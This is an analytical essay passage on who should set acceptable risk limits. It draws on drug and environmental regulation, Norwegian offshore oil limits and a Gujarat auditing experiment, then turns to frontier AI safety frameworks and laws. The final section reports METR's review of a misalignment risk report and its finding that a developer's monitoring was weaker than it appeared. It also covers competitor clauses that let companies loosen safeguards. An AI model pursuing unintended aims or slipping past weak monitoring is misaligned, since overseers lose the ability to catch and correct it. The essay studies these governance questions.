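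In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002) checked the underlying studies and found that the government had never put into effect 79 of the 90 environmental measures among the 185. Tengs and Graham had counted at least 59 of those 79 as partly or fully in use, so some of the money they wanted to move was probably never spent. Tengs replied that experts thought firms might be taking some of these measures voluntarily, which is hard to believe of the expensive ones. The data also contained duplicates, such as controlling arsenic at glass factories, which appears once at $2.3 million per year of life and once at $51 million.

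Heinzerling also objects that the numbers count only deaths, so they leave out the benefits of preventing illness or saving a river. They discount future years of life by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year. This makes rules against cancers that develop slowly look especially poor.

No agency even proposed the chloroform rule that tops the list. Nine of the ten most expensive measures were controls on toxic substances, and none of the nine took effect. This suggests that regulators do reject absurdly expensive rules. The gap between $236 and $2.8 million is still large, and some of it is surely waste. But a regulator that drops an expensive rule for a factory can't spend the savings on screening babies, because the money stays with the factory's owner.

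### Capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually gets the regulation it wants. A rule that raises prices by a dollar for each of 10 million customers is worth $10 million to the industry, which will hire lobbyists to get it. Each customer loses only a dollar, so none will spend a day fighting the rule. The industry also supplies much of the regulator's information and hires many of its staff when they leave. Economists call a regulator that ends up serving its industry "captured".

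Stigler's evidence came from economic rules rather than safety rules. In the early 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them and where trucks were less of a competitive threat to railways. The board that regulated American airlines is an even clearer case, since it admitted no new major airline between 1938 and 1978. But Congress then deregulated the airlines even though most of them objected, which a captured government would not be expected to do. Peltzman looked for signs that the 1962 drug law protected established manufacturers from competition, and found it difficult to explain the law that way.

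The usual worry about safety regulators is that the industry they oversee will capture them and make them too lenient. The Japanese parliament's inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima accident blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. The plant was designed for a tsunami of less than six metres. In 2008 the operator calculated that one of more than 15 metres could reach it, but the regulator did not make the operator build higher defences. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and Japan replaced it with an independent regulator in 2012.

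Staff moving between agencies and companies is less clearly a problem. A 2016 study in the BMJ found that 15 of 26 cancer-drug reviewers who had left the FDA went on to work for or advise drug companies. This suggests that reviewers may be tempted to favour future employers, but not that any of them did. Researchers have found that American patent examiners grant more patents to the firms that later hire them, which is quite strong evidence of favouritism. But a study of lawyers at the SEC, the American financial regulator, found mostly the opposite: those who later left for private law firms had tended to pursue cases more aggressively, perhaps because winning hard cases was the best way to impress an employer. An agency that hired nobody from industry would also know less about the products it regulates.

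If the regulator of the $20 billion plant is so captured that it adopts the limit the owner wants, 1 in 200, that limit protects the neighbours no less than if the owner had set it. They may still be worse off overall, because they believe somebody is looking after them and because a court may excuse a firm that complied with the rules. Those dangers are a reason to keep regulators independent and preserve liability, but letting the owner decide would still leave the limit at 1 in 200.

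### Knowing less than the firm

Regulators usually know less than firms about how a product works and what it would cost to make it safer. Suppose the plant could reduce the risk to 1 in 2,000 with standard equipment costing $30 million a year, or with a different process costing $20 million. Requiring the standard equipment would waste $10 million a year, whereas limiting the risk to 1 in 2,000 would let the owner use the cheaper process even if the regulator didn't know it existed. Much of the criticism that regulators know too little is therefore an argument against dictating how firms meet a limit, and doesn't settle who should set it.

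The regulator still has to check whether the plant meets the limit. An inspector can see whether a valve is there, but to check a probability of 1 in 2,000 she has to judge a calculation by someone who wants a favorable result, as the FAA did when it relied on Boeing. Rules that require specific equipment are clumsy but hard to cheat, so a regulator with few experts may be right to use them for some hazards.

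Detailed rules also go out of date sooner than limits do. Since 1997, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a drug on one trial with supporting evidence, but the agency didn't make this the default until 2026, after practice had already changed. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 approvals most often rested on a single study, and Kaplan worries that the evidence has become weaker. A limit can last longer, because better valves don't change the neighbours' reasons for wanting no more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster.

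Regulators sometimes know things that a firm doesn't. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that only the FDA sees confidential information from the whole industry. It may know that five companies have already failed with the approach a sixth is about to try.

### What inspections did in California

The best evidence that regulators can improve safety cheaply comes from ordinary workplaces. California's safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which allowed something close to a clinical trial. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Random selection matters because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident, and injuries would probably fall after an unusually bad year even without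 an inspection.

The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries, and the cost of compensating injured workers was 26% lower. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. Levine (2012) told Congress that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, although that requires a bold extrapolation from 409 workplaces.

If inspections reduce injuries and save employers money, the incentive gap can't explain why employers hadn't already made the changes themselves, since they would have kept the savings. Managers had probably overlooked some hazards that an inspector who visits many workplaces is good at noticing. Toffel told the Daily Herald that the researchers still wanted to find out exactly how inspections reduce injuries.

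Each firm had a single plant, according to Harvard's summary for managers (2012), so large companies may respond differently. A study of this size could also miss a small loss of jobs. The study tested whether enforcing California's existing rules reduces injuries, not whether the rules are too strict or too lax.

The same researchers later ran a larger study of federal inspections. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the programme, which sent inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. In 2023 the researchers reported that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a fall of about 9%. They estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries.

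Both studies concern injuries that happen every year, so they are weak evidence about how well regulators prevent rare disasters.

### A biased firm or a fallible regulator

The owner of the $20 billion plant is biased because he can lose only $2 billion, so he stops at 1 in 200. Suppose the regulator is unbiased but inaccurate, and its limit is equally likely to be ten times too strict or ten times too lax.

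| Who decides | Chance of an accident per year | Yearly cost to society above the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with $2 billion | 1 in 200 | $67 million |
| Firm with $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $3 million |
| Regulator, ten times too strict | 1 in 20,000 | $14 million |
| Regulator, ten times too lax | 1 in 200 | $67 million |

The bad regulator costs society about $40 million a year on average, which is poor but still better than the firm with $2 billion, whose error always goes in the expensive direction. On this curve, that firm would do as well as the regulator only if the regulator were wrong by a factor of about fifteen, in a random direction. But the firm with $10 billion, which could pay for half the harm, would do far better than this regulator. A fallible regulator is therefore worth having where the possible harm is much larger than the firm could pay for.

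Too much caution about a medicine kills people as well as wasting money, but the table includes only the wasted money. Rejecting a good medicine can be as bad as approving a harmful one. The same is true of anything that replaces something more dangerous, such as a reactor that would let a country close its coal plants. A regulator that counts the deaths such a product causes, but not the deaths it prevents, will be too strict even if it does everything else well.

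How easily a mistake can be corrected also matters. A regulator can later relax a limit that is too strict, but nobody can undo an explosion that a loose limit allowed. This is a good reason to start with a strict limit when a product is new and could do enormous harm. But strict limits tend to stay, because the people who would benefit from looser ones often don't know it. The FDA's habit of requiring two trials lasted for decades, and the deaths of patients waiting for a drug could not be undone either. Comparing countries with different rules can help expose this kind of mistake, as a comparison with Britain did for American drug law.

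Finally, mistakes in setting the level harm different people in different cases. When the FDA is too strict about a drug for pancreatic cancer, it harms the patients it is trying to protect, though it can make exceptions for those who knowingly choose the risk. When a limit for a chemical plant is too strict, the owners and customers lose money, but when it is too lax, the neighbours may die. Exceptions for people willing to take risks would not help those neighbours.

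## What happened where companies set their own limits: Norwegian offshore oil

Since 1991, Norway has required each company that operates an offshore oil or gas field to set its own limits on the risk of a major accident. The state supervises the companies but doesn't set the limits for most kinds of risk. Norway is therefore a good place to see whether companies choose limits that suit themselves better than society.

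### How the Norwegian rules work

Norway's first offshore rules were detailed, and several authorities had each written their own, some of which conflicted. Responsibility for safety seemed to have shifted from the companies to the state. In 1980 the Alexander Kielland, a floating platform that housed oil workers, lost one of its five legs and capsized, killing 123 people. A reform in 1985 replaced much of the detail with goals and made the operators responsible for meeting them. Under this approach, which Norwegians call the internal control principle, each company must have a documented management system and be able to show that it follows the rules.

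The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, or Havtil (the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024), supervises the companies. Its public guide, *Safety and responsibility*, gives the official reason for the arrangement: only the company has the detailed knowledge, the power to decide and the resources to keep its operations safe. Havtil also fears that detailed state control would make companies feel less responsible. As in other industries, these are better reasons for having the company estimate and manage the risk than for letting it set the limit.

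Section 9 of the Management Regulations requires operators to set limits for four things: risk to the people on board, loss of the main safety functions, acute pollution, and harm to third parties. Under the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Guidelines regarding the management regulations* (2024), each limit is an upper bound. A company must consider reducing a risk further even when it is within the limit, and can't use a risk calculation to avoid complying with a specific rule.

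The state kept some decisions for itself. It limits the risk of losing the main safety functions, which are what people need to survive an accident, such as the load-bearing structure, the escape routes and a safe area to wait in. According to *Safety regulation in the oil and gas industry* (Heide, 2023), a presentation by one of the agency's staff, the yearly chance of losing one of them must be below 1 in 10,000 for each type of load, such as fire or explosion. The state also requires free-fall lifeboats with spare places, powerful fire-water systems, and walls between the main areas that can withstand burning oil and gas. Norway is therefore a test of a mixed system, in which companies set some limits and the state sets others.

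### The limits that companies chose

Nearly all operators chose a limit of 10 deaths per 100 million hours people spend on board, on or off duty, for the average person on a production platform. For the most exposed group, most companies allow 20 and one allows 25. Vinnem (2021) reports these limits in *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?*, a report on whether the agency should change its rules. The last column below converts the limits for someone who spends a third of the year offshore.

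| | Deaths per 100 million hours | Yearly risk to one worker |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's ceiling for British workers | 34 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Norwegian companies' limit, most exposed group | 20 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Norwegian companies' limit, average worker | 10 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Estimated actual risk, Norwegian production platforms | Just over 1 | About 1 in 30,000 |

The companies' limits are stricter than the ceiling the British state chose, so firms don't always pick the looser number. But the limits are very loose compared with how safe the platforms have become. The companies have left the average limit unchanged for more than 20 years, while the risk has fallen almost tenfold. People spent about 55.5 million hours on Norwegian production platforms in 2020, so a death rate at the limit would mean between five and six deaths a year. (Vinnem writes one every two years, which doesn't fit his own figures.)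 From 2001 to 2020 there were two fatal accidents on these platforms.

The agency had commissioned an evaluation of the whole system a year earlier. Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* why a "weak" limit is the right choice from a business perspective. A company has to meet its limit whatever the cost. It therefore sets a lenient one, because an ambitious limit set before a design has been analysed could later force it to reject a design that is good overall. Vinnem likewise assumes that companies want the freedom to try unconventional platforms that protect people less well.

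The evaluation also repeats Abrahamsen and Aven's 2012 argument against letting operators set the limits, but this isn't independent support, because both researchers helped write the evaluation. Their team, from the consultancy Proactima and the University of Stavanger, relied on published research and its own experience of the industry, and discussed drafts with the agency. The team measured nothing new, but it knew of few or no operators that had tightened their limits over time, and the figures Vinnem collected support this.

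Abrahamsen and colleagues doubt that the state would have done better. Like the companies, an authority can't foresee everything that an ambitious limit would rule out, so it would probably settle for a weak one. The state's record gives them some support, since the 1 in 10,000 figure dates from a state guideline of 1981.

Even so, the state's limit affects how companies build platforms, while the companies' own limits have little effect. Project teams often want to save on construction, even if that makes the platform worse to operate. Abrahamsen and colleagues describe safety engineers who resist by warning that a less robust design might fail the state's 1 in 10,000 test when the explosion analysis is done. The companies' limits on risk to workers are usually too generous for such a warning to work. Vinnem agrees that the state's requirement has in practice been the strictest for new platforms.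 This is the best evidence from Norway for letting an authority set the limit, though it compares only a couple of limits, which measure different things.

### Loose limits on fairly safe platforms

The estimated risk on the platforms is only about a tenth of what the companies allow, so the loose limit didn't make them dangerous. The state's fixed requirements probably deserve some of the credit. The unions may too, because Norwegian law gives workers a say in decisions about their own safety. Operators also have a financial reason to prevent accidents, since one that kills workers may also destroy a very expensive platform and stop them from selling oil. In a seminar talk about his report, Vinnem acknowledged that neither evaluation had covered which measures produced the good results.

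The record is less reassuring where more of the harm would fall on outsiders. Vinnem reports that the risk of oil spills has not declined as clearly as the risk to workers. It is also no lower in the Norwegian and Barents Seas than in the North Sea, although he thinks a bad spill on the northern coast could be catastrophic and might lead politicians to shut the industry. The incentive gap would produce this pattern, but spills could also be technically harder to prevent, and the evaluations don't separate the two explanations.

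A company that sets its own limit also tends to choose the unit of measurement. Some newer platforms have no permanent crew and very little safety equipment, and workers visit them a few times a year. The companies seem to reason that a higher risk during visits is tolerable because the visits are short. Suppose the risk on such a platform is 100 deaths per 100 million hours, ten times the usual limit. A worker who spends 20 hours a year there has a yearly risk of death of only 1 in 50,000. But a worker who travels between a hundred such platforms spends 2,000 hours a year at that risk, and her yearly risk is 1 in 500. Vinnem objects that people should have the same protection however briefly they stay, which is surely right for workers whose main job is visiting these platforms.

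### Checking what everyone already knew

In its invitation to bid for the 2020 evaluation, the agency complained that companies did many "trivial" risk analyses to check platforms against their limits, even though the results were clearly well within those limits. The companies could have used the same effort to compare designs or find improvements.

The analyses also tended to arrive too late. A consultant would send one to the engineering company, which approved it and passed it to the operator, and by then the project team had often made the important decisions. The industry had noticed this too, and a working group at its trade association, Norsk olje og gass (2015), wanted to use risk analysis to inform decisions instead of calculating risk levels and checking them against limits. *Use of risk acceptance criteria in Norwegian offshore industry* (Hokstad, Vatn and colleagues, 2004) shows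 that researchers had been discussing the drawbacks for even longer.

The duty to go further than the limit should have prevented much of this, but Heide observes that companies tend to stop once their calculations are within it. When they do look for further improvements, they often start after finishing the design. Changes that would have been cheap earlier are then expensive, so the companies conclude that they aren't reasonably practicable. Vinnem describes a worse habit, "negative ALARP", in which a company uses a cost-benefit analysis to argue that it needn't adopt a precaution that is already accepted practice.

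Abrahamsen and colleagues give an example of how a numerical limit can hide an important safety question. Risers are the pipes that carry oil and gas between the seabed and the platform. Analysts estimate how often one riser leaks and multiply by the number of risers. Suppose the total is just under the limit of 1 in 10,000 for a platform with six risers and just over it for a platform with seven. The operator then has to fireproof the risers on the second platform but not on the first. Managers should be asking whether it is acceptable that a fire at one riser could spread to the others and cut people off from the lifeboats, but they may never consider this if they only compare the total with the limit.

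A limit can even discourage a good precaution. An extra shut-off valve raises the calculated risk because it is another place where gas could leak. The usual calculation largely leaves out the valve's benefit, which is that it simplifies maintenance and leaves workers fewer steps to carry out in the right order. A considerable share of Norwegian leaks happen during maintenance and testing.

The limit in the riser example is the state's, so these problems don't arise only because companies set the numbers.

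### Limits when nobody knows the risk

Some of the Norwegian critics would object to any numerical limit for a new kind of platform, whoever chose it. If a calculation rests on poor data and assumptions, a result of 1 in 20,000 is weak evidence that the platform meets a limit of 1 in 10,000.

Ersdal's presentation from the agency, *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?*, gives a practical way to recognise this situation. Knowledge is strong if different teams get the same result when each chooses its own methods and data. It is weaker if they agree only when using prescribed methods and data. If they disagree even then, the analysis can still help people understand the dangers and compare designs, but it can't verify that a platform is within a limit.

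Abrahamsen and colleagues conclude that numerical limits are useful only where uncertainty is fairly small. For thoroughly familiar designs, companies can follow solutions that have worked before and look for anything unusual about the new site. For novel designs, they should learn more and build platforms that can survive surprises. For designs in between, the evaluation suggests a non-numerical rule that requires the company to argue that the risk is no higher than the level established in the industry today, taking account of how much the company knows.

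Vinnem thinks this gives up on numbers too easily. New platforms mostly combine familiar parts, and companies test new technology before they use it. Analysts can make cautious assumptions or leave a larger gap between the estimate and the limit. When they compare two designs, much of the uncertainty affects both equally and cancels out. He is right about platforms built from familiar parts, but to decide how large a gap to leave, an analyst needs some idea of how wrong the estimate could be, and for a truly new technology nobody may know that.

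Weak knowledge is therefore a strong reason not to rely on a calculated number, but it isn't a reason to let the company judge. Somebody still has to decide whether the platform is as safe as today's, and that judgement leaves more room for wishful thinking than a calculation does.

### What Norway did with the evaluations

The 2020 evaluation described three options, without firmly recommending one:

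- The state could drop the requirement for risk limits and regulate how companies manage risk.
- It could set a few limits itself and let companies decide whether to have others.
- It could keep the present system but make companies justify the limits they choose.

Havtil's *Use of risk acceptance criteria* confirms that Vinnem then wrote his report on his own initiative. In it he added a fourth option, letting the state specify how strict the companies' limits must be, either with a number or by tying them to accident statistics. He ranked this option first and advised against dropping limits altogether.

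Vinnem and Aven had once argued for doing without them. Vinnem explains that their proposal assumed an industry of a few large operators that were willing to pay extra for safety. An arrangement that depends on companies' goodwill can stop working without any change in the rules. From 2005 a tax refund for exploration brought in many smaller companies. After the oil price collapsed from about $120 a barrel in 2014, operators of all sizes concentrated on costs, and in his view "good enough" gradually replaced continuous improvement.

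Proactima's *Risikoakseptkriterier* (2023), the third report the agency commissioned, compared the four options using practical cases and found advantages and disadvantages in all of them. Havtil said the work would inform how it formulates its requirements. The December 2024 guidelines still left operators to set most of the limits.

The agency had little hard evidence. At a seminar on the first two reports, Haugen (2021) pointed out that facts showing whether the system works are difficult to obtain, because a change in the rules takes years to affect practice and the industry changes in the meantime. He also thought many of the faults in the evaluation were faults of risk management in general and had little to do with limits.

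### Norway and Britain

Britain is a possible but imperfect comparison. It rewrote its offshore rules after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators there must write a safety case, and the regulator, HSE, sets the ceiling on risk to workers. But they must also document every risk-reducing measure they considered, including those they rejected, which Norway doesn't demand to the same extent.

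Norway's and Britain's safety records both improved considerably after their disasters, according to Vinnem. For Norway, he gives an estimated risk of just over 1 death per 100 million hours on production platforms and just over 2 on mobile drilling rigs. Between 2007 and 2017, the average rate for countries that report to the International Regulators' Forum, including Britain, was also much closer to 1 than to 10, even with helicopter crashes included. These figures cover different activities, so they can't be used to rank the two countries, but they suggest that Norway isn't unusually dangerous.

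A finer comparison is almost impossible because major accidents are so rare. At 2020 levels of activity, one accident like the Alexander Kielland would raise Norway's twenty-year average by about 11 deaths per 100 million hours, ten times the present estimate. By 2021, Norway had gone more than 35 years without a major accident that killed anyone on a platform or rig, but that record rules out, at 95% confidence, only a rate above about one such accident every 12 years.

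The two systems are also more alike than they sound. Operators in both countries analyse their own risks and must reduce them further than the limit requires. In both, the limit on risk to workers is too high to constrain an ordinary platform. Norway has detailed technical requirements that Britain lacks, while British courts have given ALARP more legal force. If one country turned out to be safer, any of these differences could be the reason.

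### Ways to divide the work

The simplest arrangement is for the state to set a numerical limit on risk, so that companies know what to expect and all follow the same rule. But a fixed limit can go out of date, as the ones Norway's companies set for themselves did, so Vinnem's idea of tying it to accident statistics is attractive. If Norway had capped the limit at three times the estimated risk, it would now be a little over 3 deaths per 100 million hours instead of 10. Tying the limit to statistics works only for accidents that are common enough to count.

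Under a safety-case system, the state sets a goal and the company argues that it has met that goal. This suits unusual designs, because the company can explain why its own solution works. But the regulator needs staff skilled enough to find any flaw in the argument. Vinnem remarks that it is easy to disagree with a company's overall conclusion and much harder to show where its reasoning went wrong.

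When a company sets the limit and the state reviews it, as the European Union now does with the most advanced AI models, the arrangement depends on how closely the state looks. In Norway nobody paid attention to the growing gap between the limits and the actual risk. Vinnem suggests requiring operators to justify their limits in the development plan they submit for a new field, because it is the only document in the process that the state formally approves. The state could then reject a plan if its limits were too loose. However, when he looked at the agency's comments on two such plans, he found them very brief, with no mention of important uncertainties that emerged later.

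A third party can also check the company's figures. Norwegian operators already pay consultants for much of their risk analysis, but a consultant who hopes for more work has a reason not to report bad news. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed how much this incentive can matter.

Large polluting factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. For two years, the regulator randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements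 without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

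The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether assigning the auditors, paying them centrally or checking their work mattered most. Other industries could easily copy all of these changes except the checking. Nobody can measure a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing a platform's escape routes the way an engineer can measure a chimney again the next day.

The nearest substitute may be Ersdal's test. A regulator could choose a second team of analysts, pay it from a fee on the whole industry, and see whether it reached the same answer as the operator's consultants. If the two answers were far apart, the regulator would know not to trust either. Agreement would be less informative, because both teams might rely on the same data and make the same mistake. Honest analysts also wouldn't correct a limit that was too loose. In Gujarat, the state set the pollution limits, and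 the auditors only had to report which factories broke them.

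## Who sets the limit for frontier AI

Norway requires each of its oil companies to state how many deaths per 100 million hours it will accept, but no law requires AI developers to state a similar figure. In December 2026, the companies that build the most capable models still write their own definitions of unacceptable danger. These definitions mostly describe what a model can do, without giving a probability. The European Union reviews them, some American states make companies publish them, and the White House has begun to influence which models companies release and when.

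### What the developers call too dangerous

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced. Koessler and colleagues note that each company could define its threshold by a level of risk, a model's abilities or other factors. Most companies that set thresholds based them on abilities.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's policy distinguished "high" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, from "critical" capability, which could open new ones. Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards,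 such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security against theft of the model.

Abilities are much easier to test than probabilities, because the company can give the model a set of tasks and count how many it completes. But a threshold based on abilities doesn't measure how much risk remains after safeguards are in place. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask each of two models for help with a weapon. If the first model's safeguards stop 90% of them and the second's stop 99.9%, 100 people get through on the first model and one on the second. Both companies could truthfully say that they had strengthened their safeguards at the same threshold.

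Even the tests can be inconclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had reached its next threshold, but it applied the safeguards for that threshold anyway. This was a sensible safety margin, and Anthropic itself decided how large to make it.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk of a company's models relative to its competitors'. A company with such a framework may decide to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

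Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its own safety restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after talking to governments. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the clause to cover cases where another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It kept the broader clause in May 2025. Anthropic said that it would also press for American regulation in such a case.

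OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, allowing the company to "adjust accordingly" if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations "adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September but kept a narrower clause, which lets it adjust security for a model whose capabilities aren't "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security. Because the company can rewrite its own limit this quickly, the limit binds it only as long as it chooses.

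The argument for these clauses is reasonable. If an attacker can already get what he wants from a badly protected model, a second company doesn't protect anyone by refusing him. The clauses might even discourage a race, because a firm that expects its rival to match its haste has a reason to stay careful. In the two-firm race described earlier, a hasty firm gets 75.8 while its rival stays careful. If the rival immediately becomes hasty too, the firm gets only 45, which is less than the 49 it would get if both were careful.

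But that works only if each company can see accurately what the other is doing, and Williams and colleagues doubt that it can. Companies keep some safeguards secret and have trouble measuring even their own. A company that underestimates a rival's safeguards will lower its own for no reason, and the rival may then do the same.

Some harms also grow with the number of users, regardless of what other models are available. If a poorly protected model has 50 million users and gives one in a million of them advice that leads to a death, it causes 50 deaths. If a competitor with 200 million users copies its safeguards, 200 more people die. Attackers can also combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could do alone.

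Comparing new models with those already available can also let risk rise in small steps. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, after eight steps the riskiest model could be more than twice as dangerous as the first, without any company breaking its policy. The French railway rule also compares a new system with existing ones, but requires it to be at least as safe. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to let it cut safety because a competitor had killed more people.

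### An outside review, and owners without shares

On 20 October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims it didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

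If METR is right, the present safety margin comes largely from what the models can't do yet, so it will shrink as they become more capable. As an outside reviewer, METR could judge whether Anthropic's estimate was believable, and it evidently saw material that the public did not. But it had no power to set a limit on the risk or to stop a model that exceeded it.

Anthropic has also tried to change the incentives of the people who run it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold shares in the company. This should narrow the incentive gap, because the trustees don't get richer when the company skips a safeguard. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, Fortune reported that a single share, held through a company belonging to the seven founders, would carry 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election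 of those directors. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

The arrangement gives public shareholders almost no control, so they can't easily force Anthropic to take more risk. But even a board that cares only about safety has to decide what to do when a rival is about to release a similar model, and a careful firm is at a disadvantage against a hasty one. The people at risk can't vote for the trustees. The trust may well produce better decisions than an ordinary board would, but it doesn't give the company any more right to make them for everyone else.

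### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice published in 2025, describes one way to comply. The experts who led the drafting assumed that these obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

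The central provision is Measure 4.1. For each systemic risk, the company divides its models' possible abilities into tiers, including at least one the model hasn't reached. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justifies why that method will keep the risk acceptable. It then applies the method to the model, with a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead.

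The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model may become more capable after the assessment, that the tests may not have revealed everything it can do, and that people may get round the safeguards. Suppose a company's next tier begins when a model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 40%. If users of earlier models found ways to raise such scores by 15 points within a few months, the company should treat the new model as having reached that tier.

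The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify how large it must be or how much risk is acceptable. The company decides both and gives its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached, which should at least give officials some warning.

This is much like Norway's system, with two differences. A Norwegian company must set an upper limit on risk, whereas an AI company can base its criteria entirely on a model's abilities. The AI company must also justify its criteria, which Vinnem wanted Norway to require. The AI Act also lets the Commission make a developer restrict or recall a model, so in principle officials can overrule a company that accepts too much risk.

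Whether they do will depend on how well they can follow the company's reasoning. The Code's lead drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They praised its technical staff but said there were too few of them, with so many urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to track where the technology was going. They also thought Europe would lose the best candidates to Britain's AI Security Institute, which hires faster and pays unusually well for government. In Norway, the agency's comments on two development plans were very brief, and a short-staffed AI Office's comments could easily be just as brief.

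The Code doesn't fully settle what happens to the competitor clauses. According to Williams and colleagues, it seems to let companies judge some security risks against models that anyone can download, but it is less clear whether they may do the same for safety risks.

### California and New York

American states have moved in a similar direction. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. When the California and New York laws were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said they shared this feature. It attributed their focus on transparency partly to the controversy over an earlier California bill that had relied more on liability.

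California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

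Both American laws define a catastrophe, roughly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but they let the company decide how unlikely it has to be. HSE's limit on societal risk used an accident close to that size, but HSE also set how rare it had to be, no more than once in 5,000 years.

These laws also require the harm to come from a single incident, so a model that contributed to one death in each of 60 separate incidents would not have caused a catastrophe under them. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an early federal draft left out the words "single incident", so it might have covered harm that builds up gradually.

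New York came closer to setting a limit. Its legislature first passed a version that would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable" risk of critical harm. The limit was vague, but a court or an attorney general could have disagreed with the company about what counted as unreasonable. Negotiations with the governor removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

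Requiring companies to follow the frameworks they publish is better than letting them ignore their commitments, but it gives them a reason to promise little. Norwegian operators chose weak limits because they had to meet them regardless of cost. An AI company that faces a fine for breaking its own framework has the same reason to write a vague one.

### From voluntary testing to something like approval

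In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked AI companies to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release, a sharp change for an administration that had opposed regulation (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order mainly concerned the models best at hacking and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

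The government has found other ways to stop a model. In a statement promoting a bill to require a shutdown switch in AI systems, Rep. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because they were so good at hacking. The office calls this awkward, and it was, because export laws are meant to control what foreigners can obtain and are a poor guide to how much risk Americans should bear from an American product.

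*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the administration's approach amounted to approval before release. A White House group called the SI Force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, they will have the same arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat.

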